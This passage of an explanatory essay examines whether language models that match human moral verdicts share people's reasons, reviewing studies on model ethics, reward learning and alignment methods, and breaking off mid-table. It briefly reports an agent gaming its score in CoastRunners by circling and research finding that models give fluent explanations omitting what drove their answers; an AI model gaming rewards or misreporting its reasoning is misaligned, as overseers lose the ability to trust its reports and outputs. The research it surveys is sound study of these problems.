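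Robert Nozick called a similar strategy gimmicky. Paul Hurley objected that the ranking of outcomes in such a theory can be a "fifth wheel" that explains nothing. In the example, the theory gives Ana's broken promises a low score only because she already thinks she must not break her promises. Baumann replies that someone could have reached the same ranking without copying it, by adjusting their views about good outcomes and right acts to fit each other. That is possible, but he agrees that ethics needs more examples of theories that reach the same verdicts without this recipe.

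The procedure also works in reverse, turning consequentialist theories into non-consequentialist ones. If both procedures succeed, every plausible theory has a rival that gives the same verdicts for a different reason. James Dreier sees no substantive difference between such theories. Baumann thinks they still differ on what makes acts right or wrong. The consequentialist says Ana should keep her promise because the outcome is better, while Ana says she should keep it because she gave her word.

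This disagreement can have practical effects if the theories match only on what people should do. Baumann discusses a president who can prevent a series of attacks only by having a terrorist tortured. One philosopher thinks she should order the torture because it has the best results, which also makes it right. Another thinks she should order it but would still be doing wrong, so she may have something to apologise for.

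If two theories give the same verdict in every case, changing the features of an act can't reveal which theory someone relies on. Evidence that the verdicts are correct would support both theories equally, so a realist would need some other way to decide between them, such as judging which gives the better explanation. The match between Ana's theory and its consequentialist copy also doesn't make her verdicts more likely to be true, because if she is wrong about promises, the copy is wrong in the same cases.

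## Do language models that match human verdicts give the same reasons?

Ana's theory and its consequentialist copy give the same verdict in every possible case, but a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may match people only on the cases that someone has tried. Researchers usually test a model's moral judgment by giving it short cases and measuring its *label agreement*, the share of cases in which its verdict matches that of most of the human annotators who judged them. Label agreement doesn't measure *rationale agreement*, the degree to which the model and the annotators select the same reasons.

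In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on both verdicts and reasons. They took 500 items from ETHICS, a standard English-language test, keeping only those whose answers seemed to depend on moral considerations and not just on common sense or telltale words. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models. Three were frontier models, among the most capable available at the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and four were smaller open models, which anyone can download and run.

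The frontier models matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89% of the items. Any two annotators agreed with each other about as often (88%).

For three of the five kinds of item, annotators and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. When they called an everyday act wrong, they could select any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. When they judged an excuse for not doing a duty, they also had to say whether the duty was impossible to fulfil, the excuse was irrelevant, or the matter was morally right or morally wrong.

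The clearest difference was over excuses. Annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of their choices), while frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In one item, someone asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver says no, because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse. Every model chose "morally wrong", but two of the annotators chose "irrelevant", presumably because stealing the car doesn't exempt the driver from the toll.

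The differences were smaller for everyday wrongs. Both people and models chose harm most often, but frontier models chose respect more often than the annotators did (25.7% of selections against 18.4%), and the annotators chose promise-keeping and truthfulness more often. If the same pattern held for the son who stopped visiting his mother's grave, the models would cite disrespect more often than the annotators, who would more often cite his broken promise. The two groups might then disagree about the son who never made a promise.

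### How far apart are the reasons?

Machidon and colleagues conclude that a model can agree with human verdicts without being aligned, which here means responding to the moral reasons people recognise. But people also differ in their reasons, so the question is whether models differ from people more than people differ from one another.

When annotators could select several principles, the researchers measured the overlap between two annotators as the number of principles both selected, divided by the number at least one selected. For example, if one annotator selects harm and truthfulness and the other selects harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. When annotators had to pick a single reason, the researchers measured how often two annotators picked the same one.

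| Reasons compared | Two annotators | An annotator and a model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main reason, excuses | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Main reason, fairness | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Annotators agreed with each other about principles only slightly more than they agreed with a model, so most of the disagreement would remain if another person replaced the model. With only five annotators, the 0.03 gap could also be due to chance.

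A clearer difference between the frontier models and people is that the models' stated reasons are more alike. If those reasons also produce their verdicts, the models would tend to agree with each other on a case where the annotators' different reasons led them to different verdicts.

The shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is harder to dismiss because it is at least 19 percentage points. These figures include excuses on which people and models gave different verdicts, but those disagreements can explain only part of the gap, since frontier models matched the majority verdict on 88 to 94% of excuses.

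It is less clear what the models' choice of "morally wrong" means. Machidon and colleagues think the models were responding to the theft of the car rather than to its relevance to the toll. But in another item, someone says he needn't walk the dog soon because he walked it yesterday. Several models rejected this excuse and again chose "morally wrong", though there is nothing wrong with having walked a dog. Perhaps they used the label to mean that neglecting the duty would be wrong. If so, annotators and models differed partly in how they used the label.

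It could help to test an excuse that is relevant but also reveals wrongdoing. Suppose a man says he needn't return his neighbour's bicycle because he has sold it. The sale was wrong, but it is relevant to his duty because he no longer has the bicycle. Someone who rejects excuses only when they are irrelevant might accept this one, while someone who rejects them for the wrongdoing they reveal would not. Machidon and colleagues did not test any cases designed to separate these two reasons.

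Their best evidence may be the comparison between Claude and Gemini. The two models had almost identical label agreement (0.889 and 0.887), but Gemini's choice of reasons was considerably further from the annotators'. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not have told which model's reasons were closer to people's. The result may not hold for other groups or newer systems, because all the annotators had a broadly Central European background and the developers have since replaced all three frontier models.

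### Similar reasons, different verdicts

Annotators and models can agree on verdicts but differ in their reasons. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite when they asked the same 13 open models to judge moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

One of their tests uses dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged in that language. The researchers scored how well the models matched those verdicts, with 1 as a perfect score. The score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

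They then studied the explanations from Qwen-3.5-27B, the model with the best average score. A second model sorted these explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by how much good or harm they do overall, was the most common in every language except Hindi, with a share of 38% to 56%. In Hindi, duty-based reasoning was the most common, at 38%.

This looks like Duncker's moneylenders, where one principle leads to different verdicts. Another explanation is that the models may work less well in some languages. A model that misunderstood half of the Hindi dilemmas would match Hindi speakers poorly whatever principle it used. On a test with verdicts from Chinese annotators, the models did slightly better in English and Russian than in Chinese, which is hard to explain by Chinese moral views. Applying one principle inconsistently could also cause disagreement, as it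 did for Hammond's laboratory pairs.

"Utilitarian" is also a broad label, since two explanations can both weigh consequences and still disagree about whose welfare counts. One expert checked the sorting on 40 explanations in English and Hindi. So Farid and colleagues provide good evidence that a model's verdicts change with the language, but weaker evidence that its reasons stay the same.

The similarity doesn't seem to come from copying. A different model, OLMo-2-32B, has public training texts, and only about 3% of the text in its English answers matched them word for word. The share was similarly low in other languages.

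### Predicting a country's opinions

A model can also predict what people in a country think without applying their view in its own verdicts. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with two international surveys. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they found 19 kinds of behaviour, from divorce to political violence, and a Pew survey covered 8 topics in 39 countries. Ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correlated at 0.504 with the World Values Survey and 0.618 with the Pew survey.

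These correlations combine differences between topics with differences between countries. People in most places object to stealing more than to divorce, so a model could get a fairly high correlation by predicting the same ranking everywhere, without capturing how Egypt differs from Sweden. The researchers also counted missing answers to the World Values Survey as 0 on a scale from 1 to 10, which makes countries look stricter when more of their people declined to answer.

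*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) looked directly at differences between countries and found that very small, older models made them much smaller than they are in the surveys. Farid and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which models still represented Western opinion better than non-Western opinion, and a study from the same year in which models reproduced human verdicts more readily when people largely agreed than when they were divided.

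A language model could predict people's verdicts perfectly and still be wrong about their reasons. For example, it might correctly predict that most Hindus in northern India would refuse a meat dish, but wrongly explain this by concern for the animal.

### Who should get the kidney?

A model's choices between two options can show which features it relies on, without anyone having to ask for its reasons. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses cases from earlier research in which people decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

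In one experiment, each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These traits make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The researchers compared the choices of 289 people with those of nine models, including GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and three versions of Gemini.

All the models agreed with people about which two kinds of patient should come first and which two should come last. When a young patient who rarely drank competed with an old heavy drinker, age and drinking both favoured the young patient. But when the young patient was the heavy drinker, people generally still chose the younger one, while many models chose the older one. Groups A and B in the goat village split over the nephew in the same way.

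Some models followed one feature regardless of the others. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the patient who drank less. People usually put age first, but sometimes preferred an older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

The models did not match people on every simple case. In another experiment, some pairs of patients differed only in how many family members depended on them. People favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

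Dickerson and colleagues also used pairs of patients that earlier researchers had chosen because people disagreed about them. In several of these pairs, most models preferred a different patient than most people did. The models gave more weight to how many years the patient would gain, while people cared more about how long the patient had been waiting.

In these pairs, a large minority of people would side with the models, so the majority isn't an obvious standard. The models' choices also varied far less than people's. In the experiment that included dependants, people made the less popular choice 17% of the time, against 0.2 to 6% for the models. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, people chose it much more often than the models did. Repeated runs of one model would be expected to vary less than a crowd does, but a hospital that consulted such a model would still get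 a firm answer where people hesitate.

Most of the human participants came from Western countries, so this study can't show whether the models' priorities are closer to those of people elsewhere. The models are also several generations old.

### Does the stated reason affect the verdict?

A model's stated reason, like a person's, may not be the one that led to its verdict, partly because of the order in which the model writes. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. In the format that Machidon and colleagues describe, the model gives its verdict before its reasons, so the written reasons could not have influenced the verdict. The model may have taken the same considerations into account before it wrote anything, but the text alone can't show this.

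Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This can reward an explanation for sounding wise, whether or not it affected the verdict.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning may not explain the answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models could give fluent explanations that left out what had led to their answers. A 2025 study found the same problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which both reason in writing before they answer.

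Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including one about a broken promise, and had another model grade their explanations on Kohlberg's six-stage scale. The grader placed 86% of the explanations in the top two stages, where reasoning appeals to abstract principles such as human rights. About 20% of human answers reach those stages. Each model's explanations also stayed at about the same stage across the dilemmas, whereas people's usually vary. The researchers suspect that the models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds.

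They also report that some models, including Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage explanations for actions more typical of lower stages. This is weaker evidence that the explanations are empty, because actions don't really have stages in Kohlberg's theory. He thought people at the same stage could choose either action.

*RFEval* (2026) defines a model's reasoning as faithful if the reasoning and the answer take the same position throughout and the reasoning influences what follows. To test the second condition, researchers insert reasoning for the opposite position and check whether the model's later reasoning or its answer changes. For example, if a model condemns a son for breaking a promise to someone who has died, they might insert an argument that promises to the dead aren't binding. If the model still condemns him exactly as before, its reasoning about the promise probably had little effect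 on its verdict.

Even if the verdict changes, we can't be sure that the promise was the model's actual reason, because the model might follow any confident argument it is given.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that three small models internally represent the style of moral reasoning, such as whether a text appeals to rules or to consequences, separately from whether the verdict is favourable. A model's explanation could therefore change in style while its verdict stays the same. But the study's texts paired each style with each verdict, which makes it easier to find the two represented separately. The result also doesn't show what a model relies on when it judges a new case.

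Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the ability to predict a population's verdicts from the ability to derive a verdict correctly from a moral theory. A model can have either ability without the other. For example, it could cite the right principle, apply it without mistakes and reach a verdict that most people reject. They reviewed nine tests of moral judgment and found none that met all their criteria for judging moral reasoning, such as checking whether a model can pick out the morally relevant features of a case. Even a valid justification may not be the reason the model reached its verdict, because a model can produce a sound argument for a verdict it would have given anyway.

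### Changing one feature at a time

The test for operative reasons works for models as it does for people. In the toll-booth item, one could replace the stolen car with a borrowed one and ask again. A model that rejected the excuse only because of the theft should now accept it. If it still rejects the excuse, the theft wasn't necessary for its verdict, though it might have been enough by itself.

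Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models using 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule to achieve some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They wrote up to three new versions of each dilemma. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third made the victims family members or others close to the person deciding.

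The changes generally made the models more willing to break the rule, most often by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models. The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Their answers shifted in the same direction, but the close relationship had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by the vivid suffering (10.5) and the benefits (8.3).

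Only the version that changes the relationship clearly alters a fact about the case. The other two mostly draw attention to consequences or suffering that the original already implied, so a change in the verdict may depend on what the wording emphasises. Sensitivity to emphasis matters to anyone using a model, but it is different from sensitivity to family ties.

The researchers also checked whether models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas changed their verdicts in the same cases as people. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's changes correlated more strongly with people's when the new version stressed benefits (0.52, against 0.40 for GPT-4o mini) or suffering (0.61 against 0.50). Agreement on the original dilemmas was therefore a poor guide to whether a model's verdicts would change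 in the same cases as people's.

These correlations are uncertain, however. If the researchers spread the participants evenly, about 33 people judged each version of a dilemma. The measured change for a single dilemma would then have a standard error of roughly 12 points, which is as large as the average change that Sauter and Schirmer found for close relationships. With that much error, even a model that responded exactly as people do would often appear to respond differently.

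*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a clearer difference between models and people. Adding positive emotion to a case raised models' ratings of how acceptable an act was by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and adding negative emotion lowered them by up to 1.15. People's ratings showed no such systematic change. People did respond to emotional detail in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, but that detail described suffering the act would relieve, which is itself a reason to act.

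### Changing the facts in several languages

Neither of these studies compared cultures, but a few researchers have come closer by varying the language along with the case. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the language of the dilemma from the language in which the model writes its reasoning, which most tests change together. They gave 13 models dilemmas in English or Chinese and sometimes asked for the reasoning in the other language. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of the dilemma. This suggests that what a model writes while reasoning can affect its verdict, although the change of language might affect the verdict without changing the reasons.

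In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) changed a fact about the situation and compared nine languages. Whether it is wrong to bribe an official or evade tax may depend on whether the state works. A Dane can usually get a permit without paying a bribe, but someone in a more corrupt country may have no other way to get one. If people's experience of their institutions affects how they write about such acts, a model trained on their writing might judge a bribe more leniently in Bengali than in Danish.

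Powdthavee wrote 15 pairs of stories about acts such as bribery and tax evasion. One version in each pair stated that the institution had failed, and the other left this open. Nine more stories were about private matters, such as deceiving a friend. Six models rated how acceptable the acts were on a scale from 1 to 5, and Powdthavee measured how much each story's average rating varied between languages.

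When the stories left the state of the institution open, ratings varied more between languages than for the private stories (p = 0.007). When the stories described the failure, ratings did not vary significantly more than for the private stories (p = 0.142). This fits the idea that stating the facts makes ratings more alike across languages. But the direct comparison between the two versions, which Powdthavee had chosen in advance as the main test, was not significant (p = 0.086).

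The translations may also have contributed to the difference. GPT-4o translated each story that described the failure twice, once literally and once more naturally, but translated the stories that left it open only literally. Averaging over two wordings tends to cancel out accidents of phrasing, so this alone could make the languages look more alike.

Powdthavee suggests that developers train models to give consistent answers about corruption, and that words such as "government official" trigger those answers in every language. Duncker's question suggests another possibility. If a story doesn't say whether the officials are honest, the model may make different assumptions in Danish and in Bengali, and so judge two different acts. Once the story supplies the missing fact, the act is the same in both languages. The model could be applying the same principle whether or not the story includes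 that fact.

One could decide between these explanations by mentioning an official without saying whether the institution works. Powdthavee in effect did this in an earlier study, asking, for example, whether it is acceptable to make an informal payment to a government official for a permit. Ratings for these questions varied no more between languages than ratings for private matters did. This slightly favours Powdthavee's explanation, since the questions didn't say whether the institution works.

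If models absorb people's experience of their institutions, the languages whose ratings differ most should come from countries whose institutions differ most. In the stories that left the facts open, the correlation between these differences was only 0.158, which could easily be chance. It rose to 0.517 without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to exclude Chinese after seeing the results. The correlation should have been weaker in the earlier study, where the questions named the institution, but it was 0.376, which could also be chance.

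In some of Powdthavee's stories, such as those about officials who extort money, the models were more lenient in Hindi and Bengali than in Danish and Japanese. Powdthavee tested only models, so we don't know whether speakers of these languages would differ in the same way, or whether they would agree more if they learned that the officials were corrupt.

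## Can an AI system be trained on verdicts that people share for different reasons?

A model trained on the judgments of people who agree for different reasons can learn to match those judgments in familiar cases. But in a case where those reasons lead to different verdicts, the model's output must depend on something other than the judgments it was trained on.

### How a model learns from people's choices

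A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then use human judgments to adjust how it answers. In the simplest method, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe a more popular method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which has three steps:

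1. People compare answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Developers usually assume that people choose the better answer more reliably when it is much better. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that someone prefers the first is e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂). The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if the first answer scores 2 points higher.

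The choices don't include reasons. Ana and Tom would both prefer an answer that condemns the son who broke his promise, so the reward model would learn the same thing from either of them.

### Many reward functions fit the same data

A *reward function* gives a number to everything that can happen in a situation, with higher numbers for better results. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much can be learned about someone's reward function from unlimited data of different kinds. Usually several reward functions fit the data equally well, which researchers call *partial identifiability*. The data are still good enough for a particular use if every reward function that fits them gives the same result in that use.

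Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare every possible course of events, and make mistakes exactly as the formula above predicts, their choices determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment. The reward for anything else could be any number. If nobody in a village could harm an owner without also breaking custom, no comparison would involve harm alone, so any score for harm alone would fit the data.

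The mistakes are useful because they show how close two options are in value. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals only how she ranks the options. If a villager always prefers a healthy goat to a lame one and a lame one to a dead one, we can't tell whether she would let a goat go lame to avoid a one-in-ten chance of its death. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some settings, comparisons without mistakes never contain enough information to find the best behaviour.

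Learning from people's actions leaves more uncertainty about what they value. Suppose half the goats that villagers lend out come back healthy and half come back sick. The villagers value a healthy return at 0 and a sick one at −10, so lending is worth −5 on average. A model that learned only this average might have the values backwards, with −10 for a healthy goat and 0 for a sick one. If a vet then moved to the village and 90% of the goats came back healthy, lending would be worth −1 to the villagers, but the model would value it at −9.

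Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can leave the learned value of an action completely undetermined wherever the probabilities of its outcomes have changed. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, not just on the action. A sensible learning method would be unlikely to conclude that sick goats are better than healthy ones, but that would be because of its *inductive bias* (its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations to others) rather than the data.

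These proofs concern simplified decision problems, and people's mistakes don't follow a formula. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, which probably makes it less likely to learn absurd reasons for the verdicts. This training helps less when two sensible reasons fit the same verdicts.

### How a model can take sides

In the village described earlier, group A judges takings mainly by harm and group B mainly by custom. Suppose a developer asks both groups to label a thousand descriptions of people taking goats. All the takings are ordinary thefts or fair purchases, so the groups agree on every label. Each description has three sentences. The first states whether the owner loses out, the second whether his family will go hungry, and the third whether the taking breaks custom.

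A simple model scores each sentence +1 if it reports harm or a breach of custom and −1 if it denies either. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the act is wrong. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 4.6 gives 99%.

All three weights start at zero, and training adjusts them to fit the labels. In each training item, the three sentences have the same value, either +1 or −1, so the weights grow by the same amount. If the developer stops when the model gives ordinary theft a 99% probability of being wrong, each weight will be about 1.53.

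| Case | Total | Model's probability of "wrong" | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary theft | 1.53 + 1.53 + 1.53 = 4.6 | 99% | wrong | wrong |
| Fair purchase | −1.53 − 1.53 − 1.53 = −4.6 | 1% | permitted | permitted |
| Nephew's custom | 1.53 + 1.53 − 1.53 = 1.53 | 82% | wrong | permitted |
| Unwanted goat | −1.53 − 1.53 + 1.53 = −1.53 | 18% | permitted | wrong |

The model's verdicts match group A's in both cases that separate the groups, although no label favoured A over B. They match only because the descriptions contained two sentences about harm and one about custom. If those counts had been reversed, the verdicts would have matched group B's.

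The starting weights matter too. Suppose earlier training had left the model with a weight of 3 on custom and 0 on the other two sentences. Training on the same labels would add about 0.53 to each weight, and the model would then put the chance that the nephew did wrong at only 8%.

Further training on the same thousand items wouldn't correct this. If the developer kept training the first model until it gave a 99.9% probability that ordinary theft is wrong, its probability that the nephew did wrong would rise from 82% to 91%, without any new evidence about nephews.

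The developer could ask the villagers about the nephew, which would reveal the disagreement but not settle it. If 60% of the annotators belonged to group A, a reward model that matched their choices would score the answer "wrong" slightly higher, by about 0.4. A language model trained only to get the highest score would then answer "wrong" every time. If the developer kept only the items on which annotators agreed, the model would never be trained on the nephew's case.

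A real language model is far more complicated than this one, so the example shows how a model can end up favoring one side, but not how often this happens.

### When matching verdicts are enough

For many uses, it doesn't matter that people share a verdict for different reasons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often don't need to find the true reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. If a model only sorts reports of ordinary thefts from reports of ordinary sales, it makes no difference whether it relies on harm or custom. Asking people for their reasons would take time and might start unnecessary arguments.

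Matching verdicts are less likely to be enough when a model moves to a new setting. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls partial identifiability the main obstacle to using reward learning for more than imitating behaviour and designing rewards. Those other uses include transferring behaviour from one environment to another. A model that learned from villages without the nephew's custom might give bad advice in a village that has it.

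Separating cases also arise when someone has to choose between people who each have a claim, as with the two patients who need one kidney, and when technology makes a new kind of act possible. Even if only one moral question in a thousand were a separating case, a service that answers a million moral questions a day would answer a thousand separating cases daily.

A system that searches for the best-scoring action may find separating cases by itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the example of a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles and scored highly without ever finishing the race. In the play the designers had imagined, a high score and a finished race presumably went together, so they had no reason to ask which one they were rewarding. A chatbot that comments on cases people bring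 to it doesn't search like this, so the risk is greater for systems that act on their own.

### Principles that different groups can accept

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, suggests looking for principles that people can accept for different reasons, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus. He doesn't think the main task is to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found it, they couldn't convince everybody else by argument, so they would have to impose it.

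In the village, both groups might accept the principle that nobody should take what isn't theirs. That principle is little help in the nephew's case, since the groups can disagree about whether custom makes the goat partly his. Gabriel recognises this problem and cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". He thinks a real consensus would have to give concrete guidance and keep people's support after they had seen it in practice.

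He also considers Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment about what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the uncle or the nephew could decide that a nephew may take a goat only if his uncle has others. This rule settles the case, but members of group B might object that the method leaves out their reason, because they care about custom for its own sake and wouldn't know that behind the veil.

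Gabriel's third option is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure. A vote would settle the nephew's case in favour of the larger group. Voting can also make the result more legitimate, though the losing group would be bound by a verdict it rejects.

### Human rights as a common standard

Gabriel thinks human rights are a good candidate for principles of this kind, since people already support them for many different reasons. Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and colleagues develop the proposal in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022). They add that rights come with an established account of what governments, companies and individuals each have to do, and that campaigners around the world already know how to use them.

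They answer four objections. The first is that human rights leave out some important matters, such as collective goods and the fair distribution of wealth. The second is that moral norms vary between cultures. The third is that human rights are a Western idea, which Western governments have sometimes used for their own ends. The fourth is that human rights leave out animals and other non-human life.

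They answer the objections about culture and the West by arguing that rights are a minimal response to threats that modern institutions pose everywhere. They also note that people from the Global South helped to demand international protection for rights, and that anti-colonial movements used those rights against foreign powers. These are good replies to the claim that rights belong only to the West. They answer the other two objections by saying that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient.

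This last answer means that rights will not cover many separating cases. Rights will cover some others but not settle them. The Universal Declaration forbids taking anyone's property "arbitrarily", and it also protects people's right to take part in the cultural life of their community. Group A can argue that the nephew took the goat arbitrarily, and group B can argue that a custom everyone knows is not arbitrary. Gabriel describes a related trade-off. Nearly everyone accepts rights not to be harmed, but these give little guidance about what an AI system should do. Fewer people accept rights to goods such as health care, which give more guidance.

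### Asking people for their reasons

Developers could also collect people's reasons along with their verdicts. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl who is considering an abortion should do. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed them about how a chatbot should answer that question.

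If someone replied with a slogan, the interviewer asked what they had attended to in similar choices they had made. It then turned the answers into a *values card*, a short list of things to attend to. One person who values honesty might attend to whether others could misinterpret their words, and another to whether speaking the truth feels right even when it is hard. Their cards would show that they mean different things by "honesty".

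Participants next read stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. When a majority thought so, the researchers linked the first value to the second to record that the second was wiser in that kind of situation. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 links. To find the best value for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, a method that gives a value more credit for beating one that has beaten others.

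Ana and Tom might produce one card about keeping one's word and another about being there for family. The graph could resolve their disagreement by assigning the cards to different situations, for example by favouring Tom's card when nobody has made a promise, or by including a third card that both consider wiser. In about 4% of cases neither worked, so Klingefjord and colleagues left the conflict out of the graph and left the decision to the model's discretion. The model's answer would then depend on its inductive bias, as it did for the nephew.

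*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the method as a way to find a group's wisest values without treating them as competing votes. Participants liked the method, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not win. But GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers told it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. The interview asks about choices people have actually made, so it is more likely than a simple question to uncover their operative reasons, but people can be wrong about why they made those choices.

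The researchers also tested whether the values carried over to new situations. Participants saw cards written for their own question mixed with cards written for the other two, and chose which would be wise to apply. They chose cards from the other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time).

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Each participant saw only the six candidate cards closest in theme to their own value, so any card from another question had already been selected for relevance. Participants also chose cards rather than giving verdicts, and two people could choose the same card but apply it differently. Still, the other proposals seem to have been tested even less on unfamiliar cases. A convincing test would have to include cases where people's different reasons lead to different verdicts.

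OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to collect reasons. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model it told to apply the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

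OpenAI used the participants' explanations to suggest changes to the Model Spec. For example, a researcher inferred that people wanted models to notice indirect signs that someone was suicidal, a preference that an automated method had missed. But OpenAI focused on preferences the whole crowd shared and left disagreements for future research. Separating cases are most likely to appear among those disagreements. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant.

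### Written principles

Another approach is to write down the principles that a model should follow, as in the Model Spec. In *constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to a short list of principles, and developers train the model on these comparisons instead of human ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate than training on the choices of anonymous workers does. Many of the principles draw on documents such as the Universal Declaration.

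If the principle is "choose the answer that least encourages theft", the model has to decide whether the nephew is a thief. Klingefjord and colleagues object that such principles are vague, and that when several apply, nothing determines which comes first. Their examples come from an Anthropic experiment in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. One principle with broad support was that the AI should "always do the right thing", which groups A and B could both endorse without changing their minds. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects to the experiment, because principles chosen by a majority govern the model even when people who voted against them use it.

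People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on its applications, as Sunstein described, which is the reverse of the difficulty with shared verdicts. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe a study in which many groups agreed that chatbots should put "factuality" first when discussing sensitive subjects. Leibo and colleagues doubt that the groups would have agreed on the facts, such as who won the 2020 American presidential election. Gabriel's example is fairness, which some people apply only to how a system makes decisions and others also apply to who benefits from it.

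OpenAI encountered the same difficulty in its study. It admits that people could rank responses differently under the Model Spec's principle that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". The model that applied the Spec had also been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the text. Its 80% agreement with people may therefore result partly from that earlier training as well as from the written principles.

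Developers could make a principle more precise by adding the reason for it. If the rule against theft included the explanation that theft leaves people worse off, a model that followed the explanation would condemn the nephew. But group B would then have grounds to reject a rule it had been willing to accept, as the devout in Easton might reject a Sunday law whose stated purpose was to protect workers. A model could also learn to repeat the explanation without using it to reach verdicts.

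Another option is to revise the principles as new cases arise. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules that the company changes in response to experience and public feedback. This resembles the way judges extend old rulings and has the same disadvantage: the model must give a verdict in the first case where people's different reasons lead to different answers, before anyone has revised the rule.

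### Several answers instead of one

Some researchers want models to reflect moral disagreement instead of settling it, an approach they call *pluralistic alignment*. Leibo and colleagues review four versions that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. The table shows how a model might answer a question about the nephew under each version if 60% of the population belonged to group A and 40% to group B.

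| Version | How it works | Answer about the nephew |
|---|---|---|
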